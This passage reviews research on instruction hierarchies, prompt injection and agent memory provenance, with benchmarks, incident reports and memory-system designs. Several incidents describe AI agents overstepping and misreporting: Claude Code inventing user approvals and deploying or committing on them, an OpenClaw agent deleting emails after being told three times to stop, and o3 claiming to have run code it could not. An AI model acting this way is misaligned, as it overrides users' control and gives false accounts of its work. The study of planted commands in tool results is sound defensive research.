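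In the second kind, the instructions conflicted. For example, a system message might be "never give legal advice", and the user would try to get some anyway. Here the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if there was no other way to proceed.

The researchers handled quoted text as a special case. For tasks such as translation and summarizing, they planted commands in the input text. To produce training answers, they gave a model a temporary system message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as part of the data. They discarded the cases where it obeyed the planted command anyway, and trained on the remaining answers with the temporary message removed. In one example, the model is asked to translate into Spanish a text that orders it to output a certain phrase and nothing else. A model without this training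 outputs the phrase, while the trained model translates the order into Spanish.

For web search, the researchers planted commands in the results and trained the model to give the answer it would have given without them. The model could still use other information on the page, such as a basketball score.

Wallace and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model became more resistant in every main test, and also resisted commands in the output of tools that the training hadn't covered. Explaining the ranking in a system message, without training, worked much less well. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

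### Training models to reason about conflicts

Later researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and a program rewards the good ones. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to reason about how their instructions relate before answering. They began with tasks whose system message contained a rule that a program could check, such as highlighting at least eight sections. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user messages to conflict with the rule, for instance by asking for no special formatting. The program rewarded the model for following the system message. The training set had only 7,192 examples, and none involved tools.

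The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered correctly on an existing benchmark. The reminder is a short system prompt with instructions to think about how the system and user messages relate and to prioritize the system message.

| Qwen3-8B | Conflicts involving tools | Conflicts in multi-turn conversations | Tool tasks without a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 4.4% | 29.8% | 72.2% |
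| With reasoning | 26.6% | 28.6% | 84.0% |
| With reasoning and the reminder | 33.3% | 40.6% | 83.0% |
| After training, with both | 38.7% | 84.5% | 84.2% |

Most of the improvement on tool conflicts came from letting the model reason. The training added only about 5 points, compared with 44 points in multi-turn conversations. The model apparently learned to rank the system message above the user's, but not the more general rule that a tool's output ranks below both. Zheng and colleagues suggest including tool conflicts in the training data.

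Larger models may need less training. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, scored 71% on all the benchmark's conflicts with reasoning enabled. The reminder alone raised this to 91%, and training added another 1.5 points.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent OpenAI method that makes the conflicts harder as training proceeds. A second model writes the conflicting message, tries it on the model in training, and revises it if it doesn't mislead the model. The underlying tasks are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi", so a wrong answer usually means the model followed the wrong instruction. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on conflicts between the system and the user rose from 84% to 95%, but its score on conflicts between the system and the developer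 stayed at 86%.

### How newer models perform

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, testing 32 models or settings on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. In one set of conflicts, the user asks for something the system message forbids. In the other, the user gives an ordinary task, and an email, file, web page or other tool result contains an instruction the user never gave. The table shows how often the models followed the higher-ranking source.

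| Model | System against user | User against tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best models in this test hardly ever obeyed instructions in the tool results, while the weakest nearly always did. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma 4 31B scored 93% and the much larger Qwen3 235B scored 5%. Grok 4.20's results show that a model can respect the system message and still be easily redirected by a document. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the test.

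The scores also depended on the type of planted instruction. On average, the models resisted 94% of instructions to close other customers' support tickets, but only 46% of instructions to answer in a different language and 45% of instructions to misreport what the tool had returned. In the Lisbon example, many of these models might refuse an emailed instruction to cancel a stranger's booking, but follow one to tell the traveller that cancellation is free until the 12th. This kind of error is harder to notice than an unwanted action, and it would appear in the transcript under the assistant's tag.

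A detailed warning in the system message about tool results helped some models a lot. Grok 4.20's score rose from 31% to 89% with the warning, while DeepSeek V3.1's rose only from 29% to 40%. GPT-5.4 scored 94% even without a warning.

These percentages measure how often a model avoided the planted instruction. The tests generally don't require the model to finish the user's task, so it can pass some of them by refusing. McCauley and colleagues also ran control tasks with no conflict, and the models succeeded about 97–98% of the time, so refusing everything can't explain the high scores.

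Kariyappa and Suh examined why models fail. They read the written reasoning of three models and sorted failures by where the process first went wrong:

- The model **missed or misstated** a relevant instruction.
- The model noticed the instructions but **put the wrong one first**.
- The model reached the right conclusion and then **gave an answer that contradicted it**.

The conflicts were between a system message and a later user message, with up to eight harmless exchanges in between. Models generally failed more often as the distance grew. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly put the wrong instruction first when the two were close together, but mostly missed the earlier one when they were far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules were mainly of the last type. In one case, a model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, and then revealed it while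 describing its instructions in the form of a program. (The written reasoning may not be a complete record of how the model reached its answer.)

The same models could often spot a conflict when asked directly. In a small experiment, the system message told Gemma 4 31B to reply only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model still replied in English in 62% of cases after one intervening exchange and in none after eight. When the researchers asked whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, the model was almost always right at every conversation length tested.

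They used this ability to build two checks. One looks for conflicts in the input while the model is writing, and the other reviews the draft answer and has the model rewrite it if necessary. The second check reduced violations of formatting rules by 81–99% in three models, including GPT-5.3, but increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the first. Both were less effective when another model kept adjusting its messages to get past them.

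### Commands that don't contradict anything

All these methods depend on what counts as a conflict, and the hotel's email is a difficult case. Guo and colleagues define their ranking precisely. They start with every possible reply and go through the sources in order, from the system to the developer, the user and the tool. At each level they keep only the replies that obey that source's instructions, unless this would leave no replies at all:

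> R(i) = R(i−1) ∩ C(i), if the two sets overlap
>
> R(i) = R(i−1), otherwise

R(i) is the set of replies still allowed after level i, and C(i) is the set of replies that obey the instructions at level i. The symbol ∩ means the replies in both sets.

Suppose the traveller has asked the assistant to manage the reservation and has corrected the flight date, and the assistant fetches the hotel's email with a tool. The assistant could do what the traveller asked and also confirm the non-refundable rate, so the two sets of replies overlap. Taken literally, the rule then requires the assistant to confirm the rate, because it removes every reply that doesn't. Guo and colleagues probably don't intend this, as they also describe tool messages as untrusted.

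Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, have the same difficulty in a different form. They are interested in harmless everyday conflicts, such as a developer who wants structured data and a user who wants plain text. Their program splits the conversation into single instructions and uses a language model to find pairs that contradict each other. It then looks for the most valuable set of instructions with no contradictions:

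> maximize Σ w(i) × z(i), where z(i) is 1 if the program keeps instruction i and 0 if it drops it

The weight w(i) is much larger for higher-ranking sources. If a system instruction has a weight of 10,000, a user instruction 100 and a tool instruction 1, one user instruction outweighs dozens from tools. But the program drops a lower-ranking instruction only if it contradicts another one. Confirming the rate doesn't contradict anything the traveller said, so the program would keep the hotel's request as an instruction to follow.

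This approach makes sense for preferences about style, where a model should satisfy as many people as it can. It works badly for actions, because the traveller can't forbid in advance everything a stranger might ask for. Kariyappa and Suh use a broader definition, under which an action also conflicts with higher-ranking instructions if it goes beyond what their sources have authorized. This gives the right answer for the hotel, since the traveller hasn't authorized anyone to accept a rate. But the model then has to judge how much "manage my reservation" covers, which it can't do by looking for contradictions between sentences.

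### Ignoring too much

A model that never acted on quoted text would avoid all these errors but be much less useful. It might refuse to summarize the hotel's email because the email contains a command, or do nothing when the traveller says "please do what they ask".

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained a model never to follow instructions it found while browsing or using tools. They chose this rule for simplicity, while acknowledging that some instructions on a web page are harmless and useful, such as "click here" for the score the user asked about. They also tested whether the model had become too cautious. It followed harmless instructions almost as well as before on most tests, but did worse on the two that covered questions about its system message and innocent requests worded like attempts to get around its rules.

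Their training examples for web pages and translation also differ in how they teach a model to handle a command in the text. A model trained to answer as if the command weren't there might leave the hotel's request out of a summary. A model trained to treat the command as text would report that the hotel wants the traveller to confirm a non-refundable rate. The traveller needs to know about the request because the offer may have a deadline.

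A model can score well on conflicts and still refuse most harmless requests. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-14B without letting it reason. It got 62% of the benchmark's conflicts right, close to the 66% for the version that reasoned. But in a separate safety test, it answered only 13% of harmless requests, while the version that reasoned answered 96%.

Guo and colleagues therefore included in their training harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the system message includes a password and a note that it isn't confidential, so a model that refuses to reveal it fails. GPT-5-Mini's score on tasks of this kind rose from 79% to 100%. Its score on a similar test from another source barely changed, from 91% to 90%, so the improvement may not extend far beyond the training tasks. The trained model also did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its answers beat those of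 OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

None of these tests covers a user who adopts someone else's instruction. The password test changes what the system message permits, and McCauley and colleagues' control tasks use tool results with no planted instruction at all. Kariyappa and Suh's email about the next model comes closest, but they use it to illustrate a definition and don't report a test of it. A direct test could use the same email with two different requests, such as "what do they want?" and "please do what they ask", and compare how often the model acts:

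> score = P(acts, if the user adopts the request) − P(acts, if the user doesn't)

A model that always follows instructions in emails would score 0, as would one that never does. Only a model that acts on the traveller's decision could score close to 1. The test should also include partial endorsements, such as "do what they ask, but only if I can still cancel", because a model could otherwise learn to treat any mention of the email as permission.

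### Two authors in one message

Ranking by message has the same problem as giving a whole summary one label. The traveller's message also contains the hotel's words, so either the hotel's request gets the traveller's authority or the traveller's correction of the flight date loses it. Even a model that follows its ranking perfectly can't avoid this. Kariyappa and Suh's checks test whether a lower-ranking message conflicts with a higher-ranking one, so they don't solve the problem.

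Wallace and colleagues suggest separating the task from outside text by putting the task in the system message and the outside text in the user message. This works for a summarizing tool, because its developer knows in advance that everything in the user message is material to summarize. In a chat, however, the user provides both the task and the material. The suggestion also means that text under the same user tag can have the authority to direct a chat assistant but no authority in a summarizing tool.

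Ranking passages within a message would be better. Zhang and colleagues argue that models need more than a few levels of privilege. They wrapped each instruction in a numbered tag and told models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflicted. All the conflicts were within a single message, and a model passed a task only if it satisfied every instruction that should take precedence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 43% of the 853 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33%.

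These scores are low partly because the tasks were demanding, with up to 12 levels and many instructions to satisfy at once. The Lisbon message needs only two levels. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also each lost about 8 points on the coding tasks when the researchers replaced ranks with scores that put the instructions in the same order, a change that shouldn't matter. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's result on these tasks from 16% to 61%.

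Zhang and colleagues assume that the harness knows where each instruction came from and adds the tags, so users don't have to. This is realistic for a file or a search result. For pasted text, a chat application could record which words the traveller typed and which came from the clipboard. But people also paste their own notes and sometimes retype what others have written, so the application would still have to guess or ask in these cases. If the traveller sends a screenshot of the email, the command isn't in the message text at all. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) notes that earlier work on instruction hierarchies covered only text, and extends the training to instructions in images.

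A correct tag can also become outdated. If the traveller rereads the email and writes "yes, please do what they ask", the hotel's request should now count for more. The harness would have to record the endorsement and change the tag on the earlier passage. In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the levels are fixed before the model starts. None of these studies appears to have tested a user message that combines the user's own request with someone else's command, let alone a command that the user later adopts.

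## Reports and data from deployed systems

In an experiment, the researchers decide what goes into a conversation, so they know who wrote each part. Users of deployed agents usually discover a mix-up afterwards, from a published article or an emptied inbox. Their reports can show that a failure happens in real products and what it looks like. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens:

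> public reports = sessions × P(failure) × P(the user notices) × P(the user posts about it)

Outsiders can count only the failures that people post about. A dozen posts could come from a common failure that people rarely notice or from a rare one that almost always gets posted. The cause of a failure is also hard to establish, because the relevant records are usually on a company's servers or the user's own machine.

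### Approvals that nobody typed

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking the agent to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. Claude found five bad typos. It then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "no that was your message!" In a second case, Claude asked whether it should repeat an unfinished search for cheap flights. It then answered on Dwyer's behalf that this was enough and that he would check the missing routes himself.

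Dwyer was running Claude Code with its permission prompts switched off, so an invented approval could lead directly to an action. But he argues that this isn't the main problem. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects similar cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a machine with an expensive Nvidia chip, and then claimed that the user had given the instruction. In another, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

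*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a LessWrong post, describes the same behavior in sessions where Claude Code was monitoring training runs on its own. Between checks, it wrote itself messages that began with "Human:". Some contained instructions to change how it monitored the runs, which it followed. A commenter shared a log in which Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether to commit some code to the project's history. After a notification that a background agent had finished, Claude wrote "Yes, please commit" and a request to change one of the project's default settings. Claude had read one file when the user interrupted to say they hadn't typed that.

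In these cases, the model made up an endorsement, which only a record of what the user typed could disprove.

Some LessWrong commenters worry that a model could invent a user message that lets it skip a difficult test, and so break its instructions while appearing to follow them. Two of the invented messages did save Claude work, since it left the typos alone and stopped searching for flights. Others gave it more to do, such as committing code. The reports therefore don't show a clear tendency for Claude to invent messages that save it work.

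Claude's answers afterwards are also poor evidence of what happened. It insisted that Dwyer had written the message about the typos, but agreed that the LessWrong commenter hadn't written the approval. The commenter had already denied writing it, so Claude may have deferred to them. Laboratory tests of whether models recognize their own words gave mixed results too.

### Whether the model or the harness is at fault

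Dwyer originally blamed the harness, which he thought was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user. The main alternative explanation is that the model continued the user's side of the conversation. A harness normally stops a model that produces the special marker for opening a user turn, but the word "Human:" in ordinary text isn't that marker, so the model can keep writing after it. The invented message then stays in the assistant's turn but reads like the user's. That may be enough to mislead the model, because *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports that the role a model perceives can depend on plain statements such as "The following is user text".

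In an update, Dwyer acknowledges doubts about his explanation. People had reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, and a fault in Claude Code can't explain those reports. The problem also seemed to occur more often when a conversation was close to the length limit. Length itself could be the cause, but long conversations also contain more turns in which something can go wrong.

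Harness faults can be intermittent and need not affect every user. Anthropic has described a fault in Claude Code that kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning, so Claude continued without a record of why it had chosen its approach. The fault got past several code reviews and tests, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic links the fault to forgetfulness and odd tool choices, so it may be unrelated to invented messages.

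In at least one case, the model and the harness were both responsible. In May 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was working with Claude Opus 4.7. As the user recounts in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, the agent offered a choice of options, and a message appeared in Chinese saying "I choose B", with a date and time. The user hadn't sent it, but the agent acted on it. Cursor's staff confirmed two faults:

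- The program sometimes told the model to continue an interrupted reply when the reply was already complete.
- The model sometimes copied the labels that Cursor puts around users' messages, and the program could then display the copy as a real message.

The staff later said that newer versions had made the first fault much less common, but they were still tracking the second.

To find the cause of other cases, an investigator would need the exact text the harness sent to the model, the exact output the model returned, and a record of what the user typed. Screenshots don't show this. The harness also writes the saved transcript, so a labelling fault could affect that too.

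| Where the invented words appear | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In the model's output, and in the assistant's turn in the next request | The model wrote the user's side and then misread it |
| In the model's output, but in a user turn in the next request | The model wrote the words and the harness mislabelled them |
| In a user turn, with no matching model output or typing | The harness inserted them |

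A researcher could also send the same recorded input to the model many times without Claude Code. If the model still answered for the user in some runs, that would show the problem can occur without a fault in the harness.

Anthropic has changed Claude Code to address one version of this problem. According to the release notes, notifications about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to keep the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This fits the LessWrong log, in which the invented approval came right after such a notification. The fix depends on the model taking the notice into account, and there appear to be no public figures on how well it works. The release notes also include a rule for automatic mode that blocks tampering with transcript files, which would help preserve the evidence.

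Other changes deal with labelling in the harness. Anthropic fixed an attribution error in the notices that Claude Code produces when an agent stops. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) also changed cloud sessions of Cowork, another of its agent products, so that an add-on program can no longer replace the user's answer to a question before Claude reads it. But text that a Claude Code extension adds to a user's message now stays in the user's turn, where it could still be mistaken for the user's own words.

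The reports that name a Claude model involve Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Similar reports about Anthropic's newer models don't seem to have appeared. The fixes may have worked, the newer models may be better at this, or people may have stopped posting about it.

### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had deleted her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process.

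Yue's screenshots show the agent planning to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for messages on a keep list. Over about three minutes, she asked what it was doing and told it to stop three times, but it continued. She had to run to the computer and end the processes there.

Compaction could plausibly explain the lost instruction. A summary could correctly describe the task as clearing out the inbox but omit the condition that Yue had to approve everything first. But compaction can't be the whole explanation, because her messages telling the agent to stop came later. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* points out that OpenClaw apparently aborts when it receives a message containing only the word "stop", and that Yue never sent one. The program may have held her messages in a queue until the current task was finished, in which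 case the model wouldn't have seen them in time.

Yue also didn't know why the agent had been so quick to act. She says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files, but might have missed some.

Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". The agent could have given this answer even if compaction had removed the instruction, because Yue had restated it in her question.

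VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide to the agent's memory, attributes the failure to the instruction existing only in the conversation and not in a file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that the contents of one file, MEMORY.md, survive compaction. After the incident, the agent wrote a rule in that file requiring it to show a plan and get approval. The rule is the agent's paraphrase of Yue's original instruction and goes further, also covering messages, calendars and anything else external. This paraphrase errs on the side of caution, but a paraphrase could just as easily drop a condition.

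News reports disagree about the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the loss at over 200 messages, while the agent's own output refers to "hundreds" deleted or archived. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails, and cites a single press report. All these accounts appear to come from one source, Yue's posts.

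Yue's story seems likely to be real, since she works on AI safety and admitted to a "rookie mistake", though PC Gamer raises the possibility that it isn't. Outsiders can't confirm her explanation without the summary the agent was working from, which nobody appears to have published.

Users may also not notice when compaction happens. In October 2026, Anthropic brought its feature for summarizing idle conversations to two more versions of Claude Code. The feature applies to conversations of at least 200,000 tokens, and when the user returns, the model may receive the summary instead of the full text. The summary could leave out a condition the user set before the break.

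### False notes and invented actions

An agent can also preserve a false statement, rather than lose a true one as Yue's apparently did. According to Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, this sometimes happened when the model played Pokémon through a harness built by an independent developer. False claims about the state of the game got into the model's goals and summaries. Google calls this "context poisoning" and reports that it could take a very long time to undo, while the model pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. Gemini also spent many hours on a plan to give tea to a guard, which works in a later remake but not in the original game it was playing, where the tea doesn't exist.

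This resembles the snowballing experiments, but a game has the advantage that a program can check the model's notes against the true state.

A model can also claim to have done something it didn't do. In 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run code, even though it had no tool to do so. In one conversation it said it had used a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. Transluce was searching for such claims, so its examples don't show how common the claims were in ordinary use.

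One of Transluce's suggested explanations was that o3 couldn't see its reasoning from earlier turns, so a user who asked how it had arrived at a number was asking for information it no longer had. Users have informally reported something similar with newer models. In a discussion posted alongside *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, one user had Claude Opus 4.8 solve a problem in its reasoning and found that it couldn't retrieve the solution in the next turn, though the user warned that the test wasn't rigorous. Another user reported that a file Claude Sonnet 5 had fetched while reasoning was gone after the next message.

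Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, posted on Hacker News as bcherny that he had read five transcripts from a user who had complained. Claude had invented a version number for the payment service Stripe, part of the identifier of a saved code version, and a list of software packages. It had produced no reasoning in the turns containing these errors, while the turns with extensive reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason, and suggested turning it off. Because he had access to the company's records, his account is better evidence about the cause than a screenshot, but five transcripts from one dissatisfied user aren't a representative sample.

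Checking the harness's records would expose an invented tool call, but not an invented detail that the model gives without mentioning a tool. To catch the second kind, the application would have to require that details such as version numbers come from a recorded result.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

The best data on deployed memory comes from Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. European law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 80 regular ChatGPT users obtained their histories this way and donated them to the study. The researchers searched these histories for the tool results that ChatGPT records when it updates its memory, and traced each result to the text ChatGPT had stored and the user message just before it. This gave them 2,050 memories from 65 of the users.

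Only 4% of the memories followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the rest without being asked, as OpenAI's policy allows. A search for phrases will miss some requests and include some messages that weren't requests. A stored memory is therefore not a sign that the user adopted the statement or even knew about it.

The researchers compared each memory with four increasingly large sets of text. Their main measure of direct overlap was

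> match = words in the memory that also appear in the comparison text / all words in the memory

They also had GPT-4o rate how well the text supported each memory, from 1 for unsupported or contradicted to 5 for directly stated.

| Text compared with the memory | Average match | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user message that triggered it | 47% | 3.40 |
| All user messages so far in the conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
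| Those messages and earlier memories from the same conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| All of the above and memories from past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

Dash and colleagues summarize the last row by saying that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". But the 84% is an average share of matching words, so it doesn't show that 84% of the memories are accurate. The last row also includes memories that ChatGPT wrote, and the figure for the user's own messages from the conversation is 63%.

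Matching words also can't show who first made a statement. Suppose the traveller in the Lisbon example pastes the hotel's line, "reply to confirm the non-refundable rate", and ChatGPT stores "User wants to confirm non-refundable rate". Four of the six words in the memory (67%) appear in the message. That is well above the average of 47% for a triggering message, even though the traveller never said they wanted this.

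GPT-4o's ratings better show whether the memories follow from the conversation. When it had all the text, it rated 77% of them as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups would be about 185 memories. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some of the "unsupported" memories may be correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see files users had uploaded. In one example, ChatGPT had stored a user's name after a request for a cover letter, and the name may well have been in an uploaded file.

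The weakly supported memories show how ChatGPT can store a request as a fact. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. Another user asked ChatGPT to give somebody a more interesting occupation, and ChatGPT stored that the occupation had changed to creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. That message didn't mention fashion, so the detail probably came from ChatGPT.

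The researchers think old memories may influence new ones, because adding memories from past conversations raised the figure from 70% to 84%. The rise could also be due to chance, since a longer text will contain more of any memory's words, or to the memories' shared style, since many of ChatGPT's memories begin "User is" or "User wants". The average rating rose by only 0.14 points, so earlier memories may have added more matching words than real support. The researchers could check this by comparing each memory with an equally long set of memories from a different user.

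If old memories do feed new ones, this measure would miss some errors. Suppose ChatGPT stores "User prefers non-refundable rates" after the Lisbon trip and writes the same sentence again when the traveller books a room in Porto. The second memory would match the first perfectly and count as fully grounded in the user's history.

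## Memory systems that record where facts came from

The researchers who studied ChatGPT's memories had to estimate where each stored sentence came from by comparing it with the conversation. A memory system can make this unnecessary by recording the source when it writes the memory. Several recent systems do this, mainly to get facts right rather than to limit what an assistant may do.

### One claim from message to answer

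Suppose the traveller in the Lisbon example writes "Sorry, the flight is on the 16th." and pastes the hotel's email underneath. A system that keeps sources would handle the flight date roughly like this:

1. The harness stores the whole message unchanged, with an identifier and a time.
2. The memory writer extracts the claim that the traveller flies to Lisbon on the 16th.
3. The system links the claim to the words it came from, which are characters 1 to 33 of the message.
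4. It marks the claim as stated by the traveller, as opposed to inferred by a model or returned by a tool.
5. When the assistant needs the flight date later, the system retrieves the claim together with its link and mark.
6. Before doing something costly, such as changing the hotel booking, the assistant opens the original message and checks that it supports the claim.

*Provenance and traceability*, from the documentation of the database company SurrealDB, describes a record in which every stored fact has fields for the type of source, the identifier of the message or document, the position of the quote, a trust level, and any earlier records the fact derives from. This is the vendor's description of its own product, without test results.

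The Lisbon message also contains the hotel's words, so the position of the quote matters, but the harness still has to identify where the pasted text begins.

The marks in step 4 can be more detailed. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained an image question-answering model to attach a record to each sentence of its answer. The record shows which tool call supports the sentence and whether the sentence quotes the result, condenses it or infers something from it. "Free cancellation until the 10th" would be a quotation, while "you have four days left to cancel" would be an inference. Training on these records raised accuracy to 73.6%, compared with 70.9% for training on tool use alone. Reinforcement learning raised it to 78.2%, but it also rewarded correct answers, so the records may not explain the whole improvement.

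### Several sources for one fact

The simplest way to record a fact's source is to give the fact one field with the source's identifier. Zep (2026) explains why this fails for facts that a model has extracted. In its example, an agent retrieves the sentence "Patient has a penicillin allergy", which comes from a hospital record, a lab report and a chat message from the patient, but matches the wording of none of them. A single field could name only one of the three. The sources also change over time, such as when the system identifies "J. Smith" and "John Smith" as the same person, or when a new document contradicts an old fact.

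Zep's open-source software, Graphiti, stores each original message or document unchanged as an "episode". A model reads the episodes and extracts people, things, and the facts that connect them. Every fact has a list of the episodes that produced it, and the list grows when later episodes repeat or contradict the fact. If two entries turn out to describe the same person, the merged entry keeps the episodes from both.

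An application can then search by source, but Zep leaves developers to decide how the application should treat a fact when only some of its sources are verified. For an allergy, one verified source may be enough, since ignoring a real allergy is dangerous. For a statement that a patient has consented to surgery, every source may need to be verified.

Graphiti also uses the list when someone deletes an episode. It removes a fact only if no remaining episode supports it, so the allergy would stay in memory after the chat was deleted. This rule works well when each source is enough to support the fact by itself. But if the traveller deleted the message with the flight date, the conclusion that the Lisbon room starts two nights too early would apparently stay in memory, supported only by the booking record.

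Zep says it has cut the model costs of building these graphs by 40% in six months. Its account of the design includes no accuracy test and no comparison with the same memory system without source links.

### Separating evidence from inference

In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) present a system from their company, Zero Labs, that separates raw sources, facts tied to a source (such as a user's standing preferences) and inferences that the system can revise. Every item has a tag for its origin (for example dialogue, document or inference), a creation time and a pointer to the evidence. If the system inferred from one trip that a traveller likes early check-in, it could later drop that inference without changing anything the traveller had said.

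According to Zhu and Wu, a fixed program builds the store of lasting facts from the user's own notes, so a model can't add made-up facts at that stage. But the paper also describes a language model distilling conversations and files into the same store, which is inconsistent with that claim.

When the system answers a question, it may cite only items it has opened, and it should decline to answer if it can't support every claim. Zhu and Wu's claim that this "structurally" excludes fabrication seems too strong. A program can easily check that the assistant opened the hotel's email before citing it, but it is much harder to check that the email supports the claim that the traveller wants the non-refundable rate.

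The company reports 95.6% on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, and 93.6% on LoCoMo, which has 1,540 questions about ten long conversations. These are 0.7 and 1.1 points above the next-best systems, but Zhu and Wu took their competitors' scores from other reports with different set-ups. The most accurate version on LongMemEval cost about 3.5 cents and took 16 seconds per question. A cheaper model scored 92.2% for about 0.2 cents.

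Scores on LongMemEval varied by only 3.4 points across eight language models, and Zhu and Wu take this as a sign that the memory matters more than the model. On LoCoMo, however, scores ranged from 81% to 94% across seven models. Zhu and Wu ran only one ablation, a test that removes part of a system to measure its contribution. Limiting how the system searches its memory lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points, but this doesn't show whether the source records improve accuracy.

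MemIR, a research system, draws similar distinctions in a different way. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, divide memory into exact passages from the conversation, cues that help find things (names, times and topics), and claims. Only claims count as facts, and each one needs at least one supporting passage:

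> support(claim) ≠ ∅

A search may first find cues or passages. The system then follows their links to claims and discards any that lead to no claim. This should reduce errors such as counting three mentions of one screenplay as three screenplays.

The support rule prevents claims with no source, which a literal minimum rule would leave unrestricted. It might not stop the invented cancellation deadline, because the assistant did say "free until the 12th" and the memory writer could find that passage and match the claim to it word for word. The system would also need to record that the passage came from the assistant and that no tool result backed it up.

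On BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about 20 long dialogues, MemIR scored 48.3 and the next-best system scored 40.7. The gap was larger on questions about contradictions, where MemIR scored 32 and the other system 21. MemIR was also tested with the same model on LoCoMo, where another model rated the answers. It ranked first on three of the four question types. On the fourth, questions that combine several facts, it scored 70.2, behind the best system's 74.8.

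Jin and colleagues ran ablations that removed whole components, such as the claims or the cues. In the test closest to removing the source links, they mixed the claims and evidence together before the model answered, which also removed other structure. They acknowledge that writing so many types of record takes extra computation, but they don't say how much in the main text.

### Returning to the original text

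A summary has to leave out details before anyone knows which ones will matter. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a severe peanut allergy that a summary reduces to "dietary preferences". If the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the memory no longer includes the allergy.

The TierMem system keeps the full conversation in fixed pages of about 1,000 tokens and links each summary to its pages. For each question, a small model called the router checks whether the relevant summaries are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages and can then search the rest of the conversation. The table compares this method with using only the summaries and with always using the original text. "Changed facts" are questions about information that the user later updated.

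| | Summaries only | Router | Original text always |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, accuracy | 75.5% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| LoCoMo, input tokens per question | 260 | 3,980 | 7,398 |
| LoCoMo, seconds per question | 1.2 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| LongMemEval, accuracy | 67.8% | 75.2% | 80.8% |
| LongMemEval, changed facts | 75.6% | 74.4% | 84.6% |

The router recovered most of the lost accuracy on LoCoMo and cut input tokens by 46%. Zhu and colleagues report a saving of 54%, but that figure leaves out the router's own input tokens.

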